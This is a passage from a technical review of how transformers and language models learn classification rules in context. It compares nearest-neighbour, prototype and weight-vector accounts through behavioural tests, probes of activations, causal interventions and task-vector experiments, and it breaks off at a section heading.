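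Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2024) studied classification rather than regression in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs by Learning to Learn Discrete Functions*. Their inputs were strings of bits, and a randomly drawn rule gave each string a label of 0 or 1. They trained transformers on many such tasks and also tested other networks, including the LSTM, which reads the prompt once and keeps only a fixed-size summary. The table shows accuracy on the last string in the prompt, averaged over 1,280 prompts.

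| Rule behind the labels | Bits | Strings | Nearest-neighbour baseline | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule with integer weights | 20 | 70 | 70.0% | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Majority | 28 | 100 | 67.8% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Parity of two bits | 10 | 140 | 81.7% | 51.1% | 53.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 10 | 100 | 100% | 79.1% | 100% |

On the two linear rules, the transformer beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 16 and 24 points, so it can't have been using that baseline. When the labels came from a nearest-neighbour rule, the same kind of network learned that rule perfectly. What a transformer does in context depends on the tasks it was trained on.

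The LSTM, which has to compress the examples, loses almost nothing on the linear rules but more than 20 points on the nearest-neighbour task, which fits the distinction between parametric and non-parametric methods. On parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, the transformer barely beat guessing, although comparing neighbours would have given 82%. Transformers evidently do not fall back on nearest neighbours whenever nothing better is available.

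The same network can also contain two methods. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained some transformers on prompts that began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples chosen so that only one rule in the class fits them. These transformers labelled new strings almost perfectly straight after the sequence, even for parities of a few bits. On some tasks, one transformer used this method when the prompt contained a teaching sequence and a method that needed more examples when the examples were random. Bhattamishra and colleagues also report that large language models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 can compete with nearest-neighbour baselines on tasks of this kind. The models can't have memorised the tasks, which are drawn at random from a huge set, but accuracy similar to the baselines' does not show that the models use a nearest-neighbour method.

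*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* argues more directly against similarity votes. Its transformer had two layers and received 32 examples with 16 numbers each. In one task, the classes were two equally wide clouds centred at k + μ and k − μ. The vector μ had length 1 and a random direction, and k was a random shift with a typical length of 12. The best rule for this task is linear, with a constant term that depends on k. In the other task, both clouds were centred on the origin and only their widths differed, so the best rule compares the length of the input x with a threshold. Even for the most unequal widths in the experiment, a linear rule on the raw numbers could classify only about 67% of inputs correctly.

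The transformer scored 78.3% on the shifted clouds, where an ideal classifier that knows the true centres and widths would score 84.6%. On the clouds of different widths, it scored 83.0%, compared with 84.0% for the ideal classifier. Much of the six-point gap on the shifted clouds is unavoidable, because the prototype rule has to estimate both centres from the same 32 examples. A short calculation puts that rule's expected accuracy at about 79%, so the network's score is what we would expect from a learner that uses class averages well. The paper instead interprets the gap as a sign that the network only approximates the best rule.

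The evidence against a vote is a correlation of about 0.33 between the network's scores and a softmax vote based on raw dot products. This softmax vote is a weak baseline because the shift gives the inputs in the first task large and unequal lengths. The example with the largest dot product is therefore the one that extends farthest in the query's direction, not the closest one, and it usually gets almost the whole vote. The comparison rules out a vote that uses this fixed measure of similarity, but not one that uses a learned measure. When the researchers froze the parameters that determine the attention scores at their random starting values, accuracy on this task fell to 49.6%, so the network did need to learn what to attend to.

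In another test, the network's accuracy fell to 64.7% when the shifts were three times as large as in training. Shifting all the points together doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change the answers of 1-NN, the prototype rule, or a maximum-margin classifier with a free constant term. The network therefore didn't exactly match any of these methods outside the range of its training data.

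### Choosing queries on which the methods disagree

Researchers can make 1-NN and logistic regression disagree often by using many dimensions and few examples. Suppose the examples point in random directions and a random weight vector w determines their labels. Two directions an angle θ apart then get different labels with probability θ/180°. In two dimensions, the closest of 32 examples is only about 5° from a typical query, so 1-NN is wrong about 3% of the time. In 16 dimensions, the closest of 32 is about 60° away, and 1-NN is wrong about a third of the time. One gradient step from zero on the same examples gives weights about 40° from w, and these weights misclassify about 22% of queries. The two methods must therefore disagree on at least a tenth of queries.

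With a prompt as small as the five points A to E, a researcher can calculate which queries to use. If the model uses some weight vector without a constant term, its answers can reveal the vector's direction. The vectors that fit the examples span 102.5°. Half of them classify a query at right angles to the middle of this range as + and the other half classify it as −, so the model's answer halves the range. Seven such queries, each based on the remaining range, narrow it to less than 1°, enough to distinguish most of the candidates in the earlier table.

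Repeating the search with longer queries tests whether there is a single weight direction. A linear rule without a constant gives the same direction at every query length, but 1-NN does not. On the five points, the 1-NN boundary near the origin looks like that of a weight vector at 45°. For queries of length 10 in the lower right of the plane, where E is the closest positive example, the search returns about 18°.

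Another approach keeps the query fixed and changes the examples. Adding E changed the 1-NN label of q = (3, −3.5) but not the maximum-margin label. Adding a sixth example, G = (1, −0.5) with a positive label, does the opposite. G is farther from q than E is, so the 1-NN label stays the same, but G lies close to the boundary and turns the maximum-margin direction from 45° to 0°.

| Examples in the prompt | 1-NN | Maximum margin | One gradient step |
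|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | − | − | − |
| A to E | + | − | + |
| A to E and G | + | + | + |

If a model's answers match the 1-NN column, the model is not using the maximum-margin solution, but it could be using either 1-NN or a single gradient step, which is a linear rule. Similarly, a single disagreement between a model and a logistic regression rules out only the particular weights that the researcher computed with a given penalty or stopping time. The model could still be using another weight vector in the version space.

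Specially designed prompts may make a model behave differently than it does on ordinary ones. Very distant queries may lie outside the range of the training data, and the test with larger shifts showed that a network can then stop following the rule that describes it elsewhere. Carefully chosen examples may also trigger a different method, as the teaching sequences did in the experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues. It is safer to start with queries of ordinary size on which the candidate methods disagree, and to check that the model still answers easy queries correctly in the same prompts.

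### Answers that no line can produce

To exclude every linear rule, a researcher needs a set of answers that no weight vector could produce. If the rule has no constant term, two queries can be enough. When w·x is positive, w·(−x) is negative, so a model that gives x and −x the same label is not using such a rule.

Ruling out a linear classifier with a constant term takes three queries on a straight line. As a point moves along the line, w·x plus the constant rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so the label can change at most once and cannot go +, −, +. With the five points as examples, 1-NN gives those labels to the queries (−2, 3), (1, −2) and (4, −7), whose nearest examples are B, C and E. No linear classifier on these coordinates could do the same, whatever its penalty, stopping time or constant term.

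A simpler prompt has positive examples at (−4, 0) and (4, 0) and a negative one at (0, −1). Every linear rule that labels both positive examples correctly also gives + to their midpoint, (0, 0). The closest example to that point is the negative one, so 1-NN gives −. A linear rule could also give − if it got one of the positive examples wrong. The researcher can check for this by also asking about (−5, 0) and (5, 0), which are better queries than the examples themselves because a model may copy the label of an input it has already seen. If the model answers + at both of these points and − at (0, 0), no linear rule fits all three answers.

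Language models make occasional mistakes, so one odd answer is weak evidence. Repeating the test with many rotated, rescaled and reordered versions of the same examples gives stronger evidence. Suppose a model follows one of two rules but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Each query on which the rules disagree then shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the rule that the answer matches. If the errors are independent, five such answers that all match the same rule shift the odds by a factor of about 59,000. Queries on which the rules agree don't shift the odds.

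All these tests concern linear rules on the coordinates in the prompt. If the model first computes x₁², a linear rule can separate the labels +, −, + at (−5, 0), (0, 0) and (5, 0) by checking whether x₁² is large. More generally, Cover's count shows that any labelling of N points is separable when they have at least N independent features. The hidden vectors of a language model typically have thousands of entries, so a few hundred answers can't show that the model uses no linear rule on those vectors. A text prompt has no coordinates, so a behavioural test on text can only exclude a specific combination, such as logistic regression with a given penalty on the vectors of a given layer.

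## What a probe for the weights can and cannot show

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether it forms a weight vector before predicting a label, so they have also looked for one in the activations. Training a probe for the weights takes thousands of prompts, each with its own hidden weight vector and examples. From the activations at a chosen position, such as the last label before the query, the probe predicts a target such as the true w or the maximum-margin solution for that prompt's examples. Researchers usually train it by minimising the squared error, then compare its scores across layers to see where it can recover the target.

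A common score is R², the share of the target's variation that the probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average target.

A linear probe can only multiply the activations by a fixed matrix and add a constant. If it succeeds, the target is present up to a fixed change of coordinates. An MLP probe, a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, can find quantities that the model stores nonlinearly, but it can also do calculations that the model never did.

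### Probes for regression weights

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover two vectors from a transformer trained on linear regression with four numbers per input. These were the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which they call the moment vector, and the shortest least-squares weight vector. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe took a weighted average of the activations over all positions and passed it to either a linear function or a two-layer MLP. The probe learned each position's share of the average, which was the same for all prompts. These shares show which positions the probe relies on.

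The MLP probes recovered both the moment vector and the weights better than the linear probes did, so this network doesn't store the weights as plainly as the hand-built constructions do. The moment vector became readable at about layer 7 and the weights at about layer 12. Least squares would produce the same order, because its formula multiplies the moment vector by the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs. With few examples, the probes read mainly from the most recent label. With more, they spread their attention evenly over the labels after the fourth. This would make sense if each of those positions holds the finished solution, since four noiseless examples determine four weights and further examples don't change them.

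The probes failed on the input layer, which Akyürek and colleagues take as a sign that success in later layers is not trivial. This is a weak sign because the probes average over positions before they do anything nonlinear. In the input layer, each label is at a different position from its input, so with more than one example, the average blends the inputs together and the labels together, without preserving which label belongs to which input. An MLP that received the whole prompt could have computed the weights.

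The control was another transformer, trained on tasks in which every weight is 1 and then given prompts with random weights. Probes did much worse on this network, which shows that they cannot recover the weights from every trained transformer of this design. But the control network did not need to keep the examples' labels, because it could predict correctly on its training tasks by adding up the entries of the query. A probe might therefore fail on it because it lost the labels, which a network that compares neighbours would have to keep.

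The gap between layers 7 and 12 is better evidence. If the MLP probe had computed the weights by itself, it could have done so as soon as the moment vector and the matrix of inputs were both available. The delay suggests that the layers in between do part of the computation, unless the matrix of inputs becomes available only later. Akyürek and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They also found that, on inputs with eight numbers, the network's answers are not exactly linear in the query when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so no single weight vector fully describes the network on such prompts.

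Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, studied regression in which a fixed neural network Φ first transforms each input. The label is w·Φ(x) plus noise, with a new w in every prompt. A transformer can learn Φ during training, but it has to learn w from the examples in each prompt. They used 2,560 prompts to train and test linear probes on a 12-layer transformer, keeping 256 of the prompts for testing.

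The probe's error for Φ(x) fell through the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones. In one network with a four-layer Φ, the transformed inputs were readable at the input positions by layer 5 and at the label positions by layer 6. The network appeared to start fitting from layer 7 on. Guo and colleagues tracked this fitting by probing for the prediction of a penalised least-squares fit, and the error for that prediction fell steadily with depth.

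None of these targets is w. The prediction is a single number, and any accurate network must have something close to it near the output, whatever its method. In another experiment supporting their account, Guo and colleagues removed the lower four layers and fed ordinary linear regression problems to the remaining eight through a small trainable layer. The combination was nearly optimal, while a single-layer transformer alone learned almost nothing from the examples. The upper layers therefore contain a general learner for linear problems, which may or may not form w.

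### Probes in models for tables

No one seems to have published a probe for the weights of an in-context classifier. The closest recent work concerns TabPFN, a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of further rows. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave it regression tables with labels αx₁ + βx₂ and tried to read α and β from its activations.

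Gupta and colleagues first ran the model separately on many tables with different coefficients, and joined all the activations from one layer into one long vector per table. Probes on these vectors did badly even on their training data. The researchers then merged the tables into one, with an extra column indicating which pair of coefficients applied to each row. This time the probes worked, with a sharp improvement at layer 6. The researchers suspect that these probes identified which original table a row came from rather than decoding the coefficients. The probes' inputs excluded the extra column's activations, but attention can copy that column's content to the other columns. Testing the probes on coefficient pairs that were not in their training data would help settle this.

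The probe's design could also explain the failure across separate tables. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a later version of TabPFN points from sine waves and trained a linear probe to read the frequency. One probe worked across separate prompts, with an R² of 0.993. Frequency is a different kind of quantity from a coefficient, but they also averaged the activations over positions, which gave the probe a much shorter vector to learn from.

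Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a linear probe to predict labels from the activations of the labelled rows in each table, then tested it on the unlabelled rows. In TabPFNv2, the probe's average accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. A linear rule can therefore separate the classes in the activations, but a vote could produce the same separation by writing labels into the unlabelled rows. A vote that uses the attention at layer 9 has an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. Biloš and colleagues report similar results for the regression version of TabPFNv2. So even if a probe can read coefficients from this model, the model may not be using them to predict.

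### The error that no probe can avoid

If the target is the true w, even a perfect learner leaves some error, because the examples don't determine w. Let D stand for the examples in a prompt and r(D) for anything that someone could compute from them. Then

E|w − r(D)|² = E|w − E[w|D]|² + E|E[w|D] − r(D)|²

where E[w|D] is the posterior mean. The cross term is missing because w − E[w|D] averages to zero for any given D. The second term on the right is never negative and vanishes only if r(D) is the posterior mean, so the first term is a floor. It applies to a probe at any layer, since the activations contain no information about w beyond what the prompt provides.

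For the points A to E, the floor is easy to calculate if w has length 1, all directions are equally likely beforehand and the labels contain no errors. The posterior is then uniform over the arc of directions that fit. If this arc extends by an angle a to either side of its middle, the posterior mean has length sin(a)/a, with a in radians, and the floor is

1 − (sin(a)/a)²

| Examples | Arc | a (radians) | Length of posterior mean | Floor |
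|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 143.1° | 1.249 | 0.760 | 0.42 |
| A to E | 102.5° | 0.895 | 0.872 | 0.24 |

Always guessing (0, 0) gives an error of 1. If every prompt were as informative as A to D, up to rotation, the best possible R² would be 0.58, or 0.76 for prompts like A to E. A researcher who expected values near 1 could easily mistake these values for a partial failure. The same limits apply to the answers, since even an ideal learner would mislabel 20% of query directions after A to D and 14% after A to E.

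The posterior mean is shorter than 1 because it averages over the possible directions. A probe that must return a vector of length 1 will therefore have errors of at least 0.48 and 0.26 on the two prompts. For A to E, the maximum-margin direction scaled to length 1 has an error of 0.36, even if the model has computed it perfectly.

In linear regression with exact labels, the floor on the probe's error drops to zero once there are as many independent examples as dimensions. With n < d examples it stays above zero, and if w has d independent Gaussian entries, a share (d − n)/d of the variation in w remains unpredictable. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the least-squares solution as their target, since the examples determine it completely. The maximum-margin solution and a penalised fit with a fixed penalty have no floor either.

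Training a probe on the true w to minimise squared error also biases its output towards the posterior mean, whatever the model computes. A probe output close to the posterior mean is therefore not evidence that the model is Bayesian.

### What a failed probe can mean

An error well above the floor may mean that the model has no weights. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, transformers learned to classify inputs according to hidden class vectors, and the researchers extracted an update rule from the trained layers. In each layer, the rule updates every example by adding a weighted average over the examples to its input and label vectors, favouring examples with similar inputs and matching labels. It updates the query in the same way. The rule has no separate weight vector that it improves from layer to layer.

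But the model may hold weights that the probe misses. It could hold a member of the version space other than the target, as with the maximum-margin direction above. It could also hold the right direction at a length that varies between prompts. Suppose its vector has length 3 in half of the prompts and 6 in the other half, while the target always has length 1. A linear probe without a constant must multiply both vectors by the same number, and the best choice, 0.2, gives lengths of 0.6 and 1.2. The average squared error is 0.1 although every direction is right. Zhang and Cao avoid this by comparing only the directions of the predicted and true weights.

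*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* points out that a transformer could carry out gradient descent while storing the weights in coordinates that rotate from layer to layer. Its activations would look disordered, and a probe trained on one layer would fail on the next. A linear probe trained separately on each layer would still work, because its matrix can undo any fixed rotation. It can't undo a code that changes from prompt to prompt, which is how Gupta and colleagues explain their failure on separate tables.

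The weights may also be spread over positions. A network that stores one coefficient αᵢ beside each example has all the terms of w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, but no position has the sum. A probe at a single position would find only one term. A probe that combines all positions can recover w, but only by computing the sum itself.

### What a successful probe can mean

Weights fitted to the examples are a function of the examples, so a strong enough probe can compute them from any layer that still contains the examples, even in a model that only compares neighbours. A single position may contain enough information for this. In the regression experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, 40 examples with four inputs and one label each come to 200 numbers, and the activations at one position had 512 entries.

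An MLP probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Sharma and colleagues trained probes on a network whose parameters were still random, and the MLP probe predicted both targets, the frequency and the share of each wave in a mixture of two, with an R² of at least 0.99. Linear probes reached only 0.18 and 0.64 on this network, compared with more than 0.99 after training. The linear probes' improvement is good evidence that training made these quantities easier to read, but the MLP probe's score is not evidence of what the network learned.

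The easiest weight vector to compute is Σ yᵢxᵢ. Consider a transformer that implements 1-NN, with each input next to its label at one position, as in the work of Li and colleagues. The probe only has to multiply each input by its label and add up the results. If the labels are +1 and −1 and no entry of the inputs exceeds B in size, four hidden units per entry produce the product exactly:

y·x = ½ [R(x + By) − R(−x + By) − R(x − By) + R(−x − By)]

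Here R is the ReLU function and x is a single entry. On A to E the probe would return (10, 5), which labels all five examples correctly. The researcher would find the weights of a working linear classifier, even though the model has no such weights.

A linear probe on the raw inputs and labels can't recover the weights w. If the inputs are as likely to be x as −x, reversing the signs of w and all the inputs leaves every label unchanged, so w has no correlation with any single number in the prompt. If a linear probe succeeds in a later layer, the network must have combined labels with inputs, but the combination may be much simpler than logistic regression. The classifier in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ, multiplies the average by a trained matrix to get its effective weights, and takes their dot product with the query.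 If the matrix is invertible, a linear probe can read the average and the effective weights equally well, so we can't tell from the probe's success which of them the classifier applies to the query.

A probe may also read a quantity that the rest of the model cannot use. Biloš and colleagues disabled the last block of an early component in the tabular model TabICLv2, which reduced the model's accuracy by 28 percentage points. A new probe trained on the damaged activations still recovered the row labels with an accuracy of 0.752, compared with 0.812 before the block was disabled. A probe trained on the intact model fell to 0.555 on the damaged activations. Most of the information was still there, but in a form that the later layers could no longer use. In the networks of Mittal and colleagues, the right weights were also readable, but the later layers applied them poorly.

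### Controls and what they leave open

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes of language models. They assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary and trained a probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe is more trustworthy if it does much better on the real task than on the control task.

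In prompts of random numbers no input recurs, so there is nothing to memorise. A suitable control is instead a target that is just as hard to compute from the examples but of no use to the model, such as Σ yᵢxᵢ with the label of every second example reversed. For A to E this gives (4, −1) instead of (10, 5). A probe that learns both sums equally well is probably computing them itself. If it learns only the original sum, the model has made that sum easier to read, though possibly as a by-product of something else.

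A simpler check is to train the same probe on the raw prompt. If it does as well there as on the activations, the activations add nothing. This baseline has to include all the examples. Guo and colleagues used only the current input as their comparison for the input layer. That is a sensible baseline for Φ(x), but it can't predict the label under a new w, so almost any later layer would beat it. Even a full-prompt baseline can be too weak, because the probe may need far more training data to learn a calculation from raw numbers than to read a result the model has already computed.

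Researchers can also test the whole procedure on networks whose method they know. Zhang and Cao's trained loop keeps its weights in a fixed slot, so a probe that fails there would fail anywhere. The 1-NN transformer of Li and colleagues keeps all the examples but forms no weights. It is a stricter control than a network trained with constant weights because the probe can still use its labels. Researchers can place some trust in a probe that finds weights in the loop but not in the 1-NN transformer, although a language model may store information differently from both.

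Using several targets helps to identify which weights a model holds, but on ordinary prompts the targets are often close together. On A to E, the posterior mean and the maximum-margin direction are only 20° apart, so a probe that predicts one will also predict the other fairly well. Researchers can choose prompts that separate the targets. For instance, adding the positive example G from the previous section barely moves two of them but turns the third sharply.

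| Target | Direction for A to E | Direction for A to E and G | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ yᵢxᵢ | 26.6° | 22.2° | about 4° |
| Posterior mean | 24.7° | 18.4° | about 6° |
| Maximum margin | 45° | 0° | 45° |

A researcher could train a linear probe for the true w on ordinary prompts and then apply it to many pairs like this one. If adding the extra example makes the probe's output turn sharply, the activations probably contain something like the maximum-margin solution. A small turn is consistent with either of the other two targets, and the researcher would need other pairs to distinguish them. An MLP probe would be less suitable because it may compute its own answer from the examples, and that answer would depend on the probe's training.

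The position of the probe also matters. Earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so weights found at the last label before the query can't be a by-product of comparing the query with the examples. They may still come from a stored copy of the examples, but long prompts make this less likely. A prompt with 500 examples, each made up of 20 numbers and a label, contains 10,500 numbers. A vector with 512 entries can easily hold 20 weights, but it can't hold all the examples in a form that a small probe could use. It could still hold other short summaries, such as the average example of each class.

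A probe applied only before the query can also miss weights that the model uses. Guo and colleagues argue that when a transformer predicts at every input, the best place to store the weights is probably the position of the input it is predicting for, since only that position can attend to both the input and all the earlier examples. A probe at the query's position could find the weights, but by then the model could already have compared the query with the examples.

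The vector that the probe returns should predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. If the sign of the vector's dot product with the query often differs from the model's label, the model isn't using that vector to label queries. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the model does use it, because the later layers may compute the label without it.

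## Testing the method by changing the model's internal state

A transformer could label queries by 1-NN and also compute the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ in coordinates that no later layer uses. A probe could find this vector, but erasing it halfway through the forward pass would not change the answers. To learn whether a model uses a weight vector, researchers have to change the vector, run the remaining layers, and see whether the answers change.

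This problem also occurs in real networks. Mittal and colleagues note that researchers can often read a quantity from a model's activations with a linear probe, then edit the activations to change the probe's output, but see no matching change in the model's predictions.

### What each method predicts

A researcher who suspects that the activations at the last label before the query hold the logistic regression weights can test this by replacing those activations with the corresponding ones from another prompt, or by blocking the query's attention to the examples after a given layer while still letting it attend to that label. The researcher can also remove the example nearest to the query, or save the activations, hide the examples and ask the model to classify a second query.

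| Method | Replace the state | Block attention to the examples | Remove the nearest example | Reuse the state for a second query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Label follows the other prompt | No effect once the weights exist | Usually no effect | Correct label |
| Softmax vote | Little or no effect | Fails if the vote comes later | Often changes the label | Guesswork |
| Linear vote without stored weights | Little or no effect | Fails if the vote comes later | Usually no effect | Guesswork |
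| Prototypes | Label follows the other prompt | No effect once the averages exist | Usually no effect | Correct label |

The last row applies only if the model stores the class averages before it reads the query. A network that only averages dot products within each class would behave like the linear vote.

Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the query's colon to the labels in every layer. This can't distinguish the methods, because a stored weight vector also has to reach the query somehow. A language model that reads from left to right can reuse everything it computed for the examples when a second query follows, whichever method it uses. The last test is therefore informative only if the examples are hidden and one small state has to replace them.

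Removing the nearest example also changes the fitted weights and the averages, so the test is less decisive than it seems. The table shows the labels for two queries with and without E, the example closest to both.

| Method | (3, −3.5) with E | (3, −3.5) without E | (3, −7) with E | (3, −7) without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin weights | − | − | − | − |
| Softmax vote, β = 0.1 | + | − | + | − |
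| Linear vote | + | − | − | − |
| Prototypes | + | − | − | − |

Three of the four methods change their answer at the first query, so the test there hardly narrows the choice of method. Only the softmax vote changes its answer at the second query. Every weight vector in the earlier table that a model could compute from the examples also gives − at this query, with or without E.

A variation leaves E in the prompt and blocks only the query's attention to it. Weights computed before the query still include E's contribution, but a vote loses it. This distinguishes two networks that give identical answers to every prompt. For the query (3, −3.5), a network that stores Σ yᵢxᵢ = (10, 5) still scores 12.5 and answers +. A network that takes each example's dot product with the query before summing loses E's term of 15.5, so it scores −3 and answers −.

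### A transformer that has to summarise its examples

Mittal and colleagues built some networks that label the query from a short summary vector, called the bottleneck, instead of from the examples themselves. A four-layer transformer produces the bottleneck, and either another four-layer transformer or a plain feed-forward network makes the prediction. They compared these networks with an ordinary eight-layer transformer that had about the same number of parameters, using prompts of 16 to 128 examples.

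They trained the models from scratch on many kinds of tasks. The regression tasks included straight lines, sums of sine waves, the outputs of small random neural networks, and a simulated nerve cell. The classification tasks used inputs of two numbers, and either a linear rule or a small random network set the probability of each label. Three other tasks had hidden rules made of several parts: a pattern-completion puzzle from intelligence tests, a game about potions, and real data on gene activity after researchers switched off one or two genes.

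Mittal and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help when a short list of numbers describes the rule, because it would force the model to infer those numbers. On queries like those in training, all the models did well, and the ordinary one was usually slightly ahead. The bottleneck gave no real advantage on the wider queries either. Both kinds of network still did fairly well in classification, and in regression the ordinary one's performance dropped slightly less. On the composite rules, where the test combined parts in ways not seen in training, all the models again did about equally well.

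The result for linear classification is weak evidence about the method, because wider queries are not a hard test there. Tripling a query doesn't change the sign of w·x, and it makes the label less random. For example, raising w·x from 1 to 3 raises the probability of a + label from 0.73 to 0.95. In linear regression, tripling the query also triples the correct answer, which often takes it outside the range of the examples' labels.

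### The right weights and the wrong use of them

A linear readout, trained without influencing the model, recovered the true weights from the bottleneck on most tasks. It did much better than a linear readout trained on the raw examples joined into one long list. Missing weights therefore do not explain why the bottleneck failed to help.

This raw-context baseline scored 0.49 for linear regression, 0.33 for the sine waves and 0.86 for linear classification. These scores are almost certainly mean squared errors, so lower is better. The amplitudes of the sine waves were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so always guessing zero would give an error of one third, which matches the baseline's 0.33. For the classification weights, always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so the baseline's 0.86 means that a linear readout could recover very little from the raw examples.

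Readout from the bottleneck was generally good, but classification was one of the exceptions. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples needed to locate the boundary precisely, which sets the floor on a probe's error discussed in the previous section. A second reason is probably that the labels don't fully determine the weights. In their formula, each class has its own list of weights, and the label depends only on the difference between the two lists. Adding the same vector to both lists changes no label, so no number of examples can reveal that shared part, which accounts for half the variation in the weights. If this is right, even a perfect learner would have an error of at least 0.5.

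Explicitly training the bottleneck to contain the true weights improved results only on the pattern puzzle, and only slightly. Replacing the prediction network with the correct formula was the only change that made a large difference. It failed only for regression on the outputs of random neural networks, whose weights are probably too hard to infer from examples.

A likely reason the learned prediction network does worse than the formula is that multiplying w by x is hard for a ReLU network. A few ReLU units can multiply an input by a label of +1 or −1, as we saw, but when both factors vary continuously, the network can only approximate their product with linear pieces. Training makes this approximation accurate in the range of the training queries. Outside that range, the output continues along the last piece, whose slope may not match w.

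On linear regression with 50 to 250 input dimensions, the weights were easier to read when the model was larger, the prompt was longer or the inputs had fewer dimensions. Even with more capacity, the ordinary transformer reliably did better than the bottleneck model on unfamiliar queries, unless the bottleneck model had the correct formula.

The ordinary transformer was free to compare the query with the examples, and it generalised at least as well as a model that could not. This result undermines calling nearest-neighbour methods "shortcuts". Mittal and colleagues conclude that either the transformer's shortcuts are harmless, if it uses any, or finding the right weights is not enough. One of their regression tasks also shows that comparison can be the right method. Its labels came from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are similar at nearby points, so the best prediction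 depends on how similar the query is to each example.

### Searching for the state that carries a variable

Mittal and colleagues also applied distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others developed, to test whether their models used the information recovered by the readout. The method starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, such as a weight vector w, and searches for the part of the activations that holds it.

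1. Run the model on two prompts, the base and the source, which have different values of the variable.
2. Rotate the activations at a chosen place into new coordinates, and replace a few of the base's coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back, let the remaining layers run, and compare the answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts when only this variable changes.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the answers match as often as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

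The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of correct answers on pairs of prompts that the search has not used. It needs a baseline because the correct answer often stays the same when the variable changes. If a researcher swaps one random weight vector for another, for example, half of all queries keep their label, and an intervention with no effect would score 50%. Mittal and colleagues therefore report

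(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy without any intervention. With a baseline of 50%, an accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8.

The paper describes the search for a subspace in the potion game, whose hidden rules have three parts with 167,424 possible combinations. The researchers changed one part at a time and looked for a ten-dimensional subspace that encoded it. In the bottleneck, swapping this subspace produced the correct answers for the changed rules. In the ordinary transformer, they did not find a subspace that did this.

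Part of the success follows from the design. The prediction network receives information about the examples only through the bottleneck, so swapping the whole bottleneck must give exactly the source's answer. The search also showed that the three parts of the rule can be changed separately. The failure in the ordinary model is harder to interpret, because the model may compare the query with the examples directly, or it may spread the rule over several layers and positions. Neither result shows whether an ordinary transformer trained on linear classification uses a stored weight vector, because the potion game has no such vector.

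### Task vectors in language models

There is better evidence that pretrained language models can use a summary of their examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) studied seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. In the prompts, an arrow separated each input from its output, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →".

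"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" first replaced the query with a dummy, such as "Plum", and saved the activations at the final arrow after a chosen layer. This saved state is the task vector. The paper then gave the model only the real query and an arrow, without any examples, and inserted the task vector at the same layer. The models kept around 80–90% of their normal accuracy. Without examples or a task vector, they reached only 10–20%. The best layer for insertion was in the middle of the network and similar across models.

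This experiment combines two of the tests in the table of predictions. The models reused a state for a second query, and their later layers had no access to the examples. Hendel and colleagues also tried the replacement test, in which they left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the task vector of another.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the first task, normal run | Accuracy on the second task, after insertion |
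|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | Form ending in -ing | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The models mostly followed the inserted vector even though they could still attend to the examples. A softmax vote can't explain this. If the vote took place before the insertion, the vector would contain the answer for "Plum", not the real query. If it took place afterwards, the first experiment would have failed, because it had no examples to compare.

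But a vote among the examples' labels could not do most of these tasks, because the correct output, such as the capital of a new country, is not among the outputs in the prompt. In classification, the correct label nearly always appears in the prompt, so a model that uses task vectors to name capitals may still classify sentiment by a vote.

A task vector may only identify which known skill to apply, rather than contain fitted weights, since the models already know French and the alphabet from training. Some of Hendel and colleagues' results suggest this. They made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy queries, and the vectors for each task formed a tight cluster. Fitted weights would depend more on the particular examples, at least in short prompts. When they converted vectors for French–English translation into the words that the model associated with them, "English" was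 among the top ten, although it never appeared in the prompt. The later layers could also combine the vector with the query in some way other than a dot product.

To test whether such a vector contains weights, researchers would need to use a new random w in each prompt, so that the model can't recognise the rule from training. If the vector does contain weights, it should change continuously with w. Swapping it between two prompts whose weights are 10° apart should turn the model's boundary by about 10°. There is no reason to expect this from a vector that only identifies a known skill.

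Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and that a more complex task may need more than one vector. They also don't explain how the model forms the vector or how later layers use it. The models' 10–20% loss of accuracy may come from such gaps, or from the query also using the examples directly.

### When a flexible search finds too much

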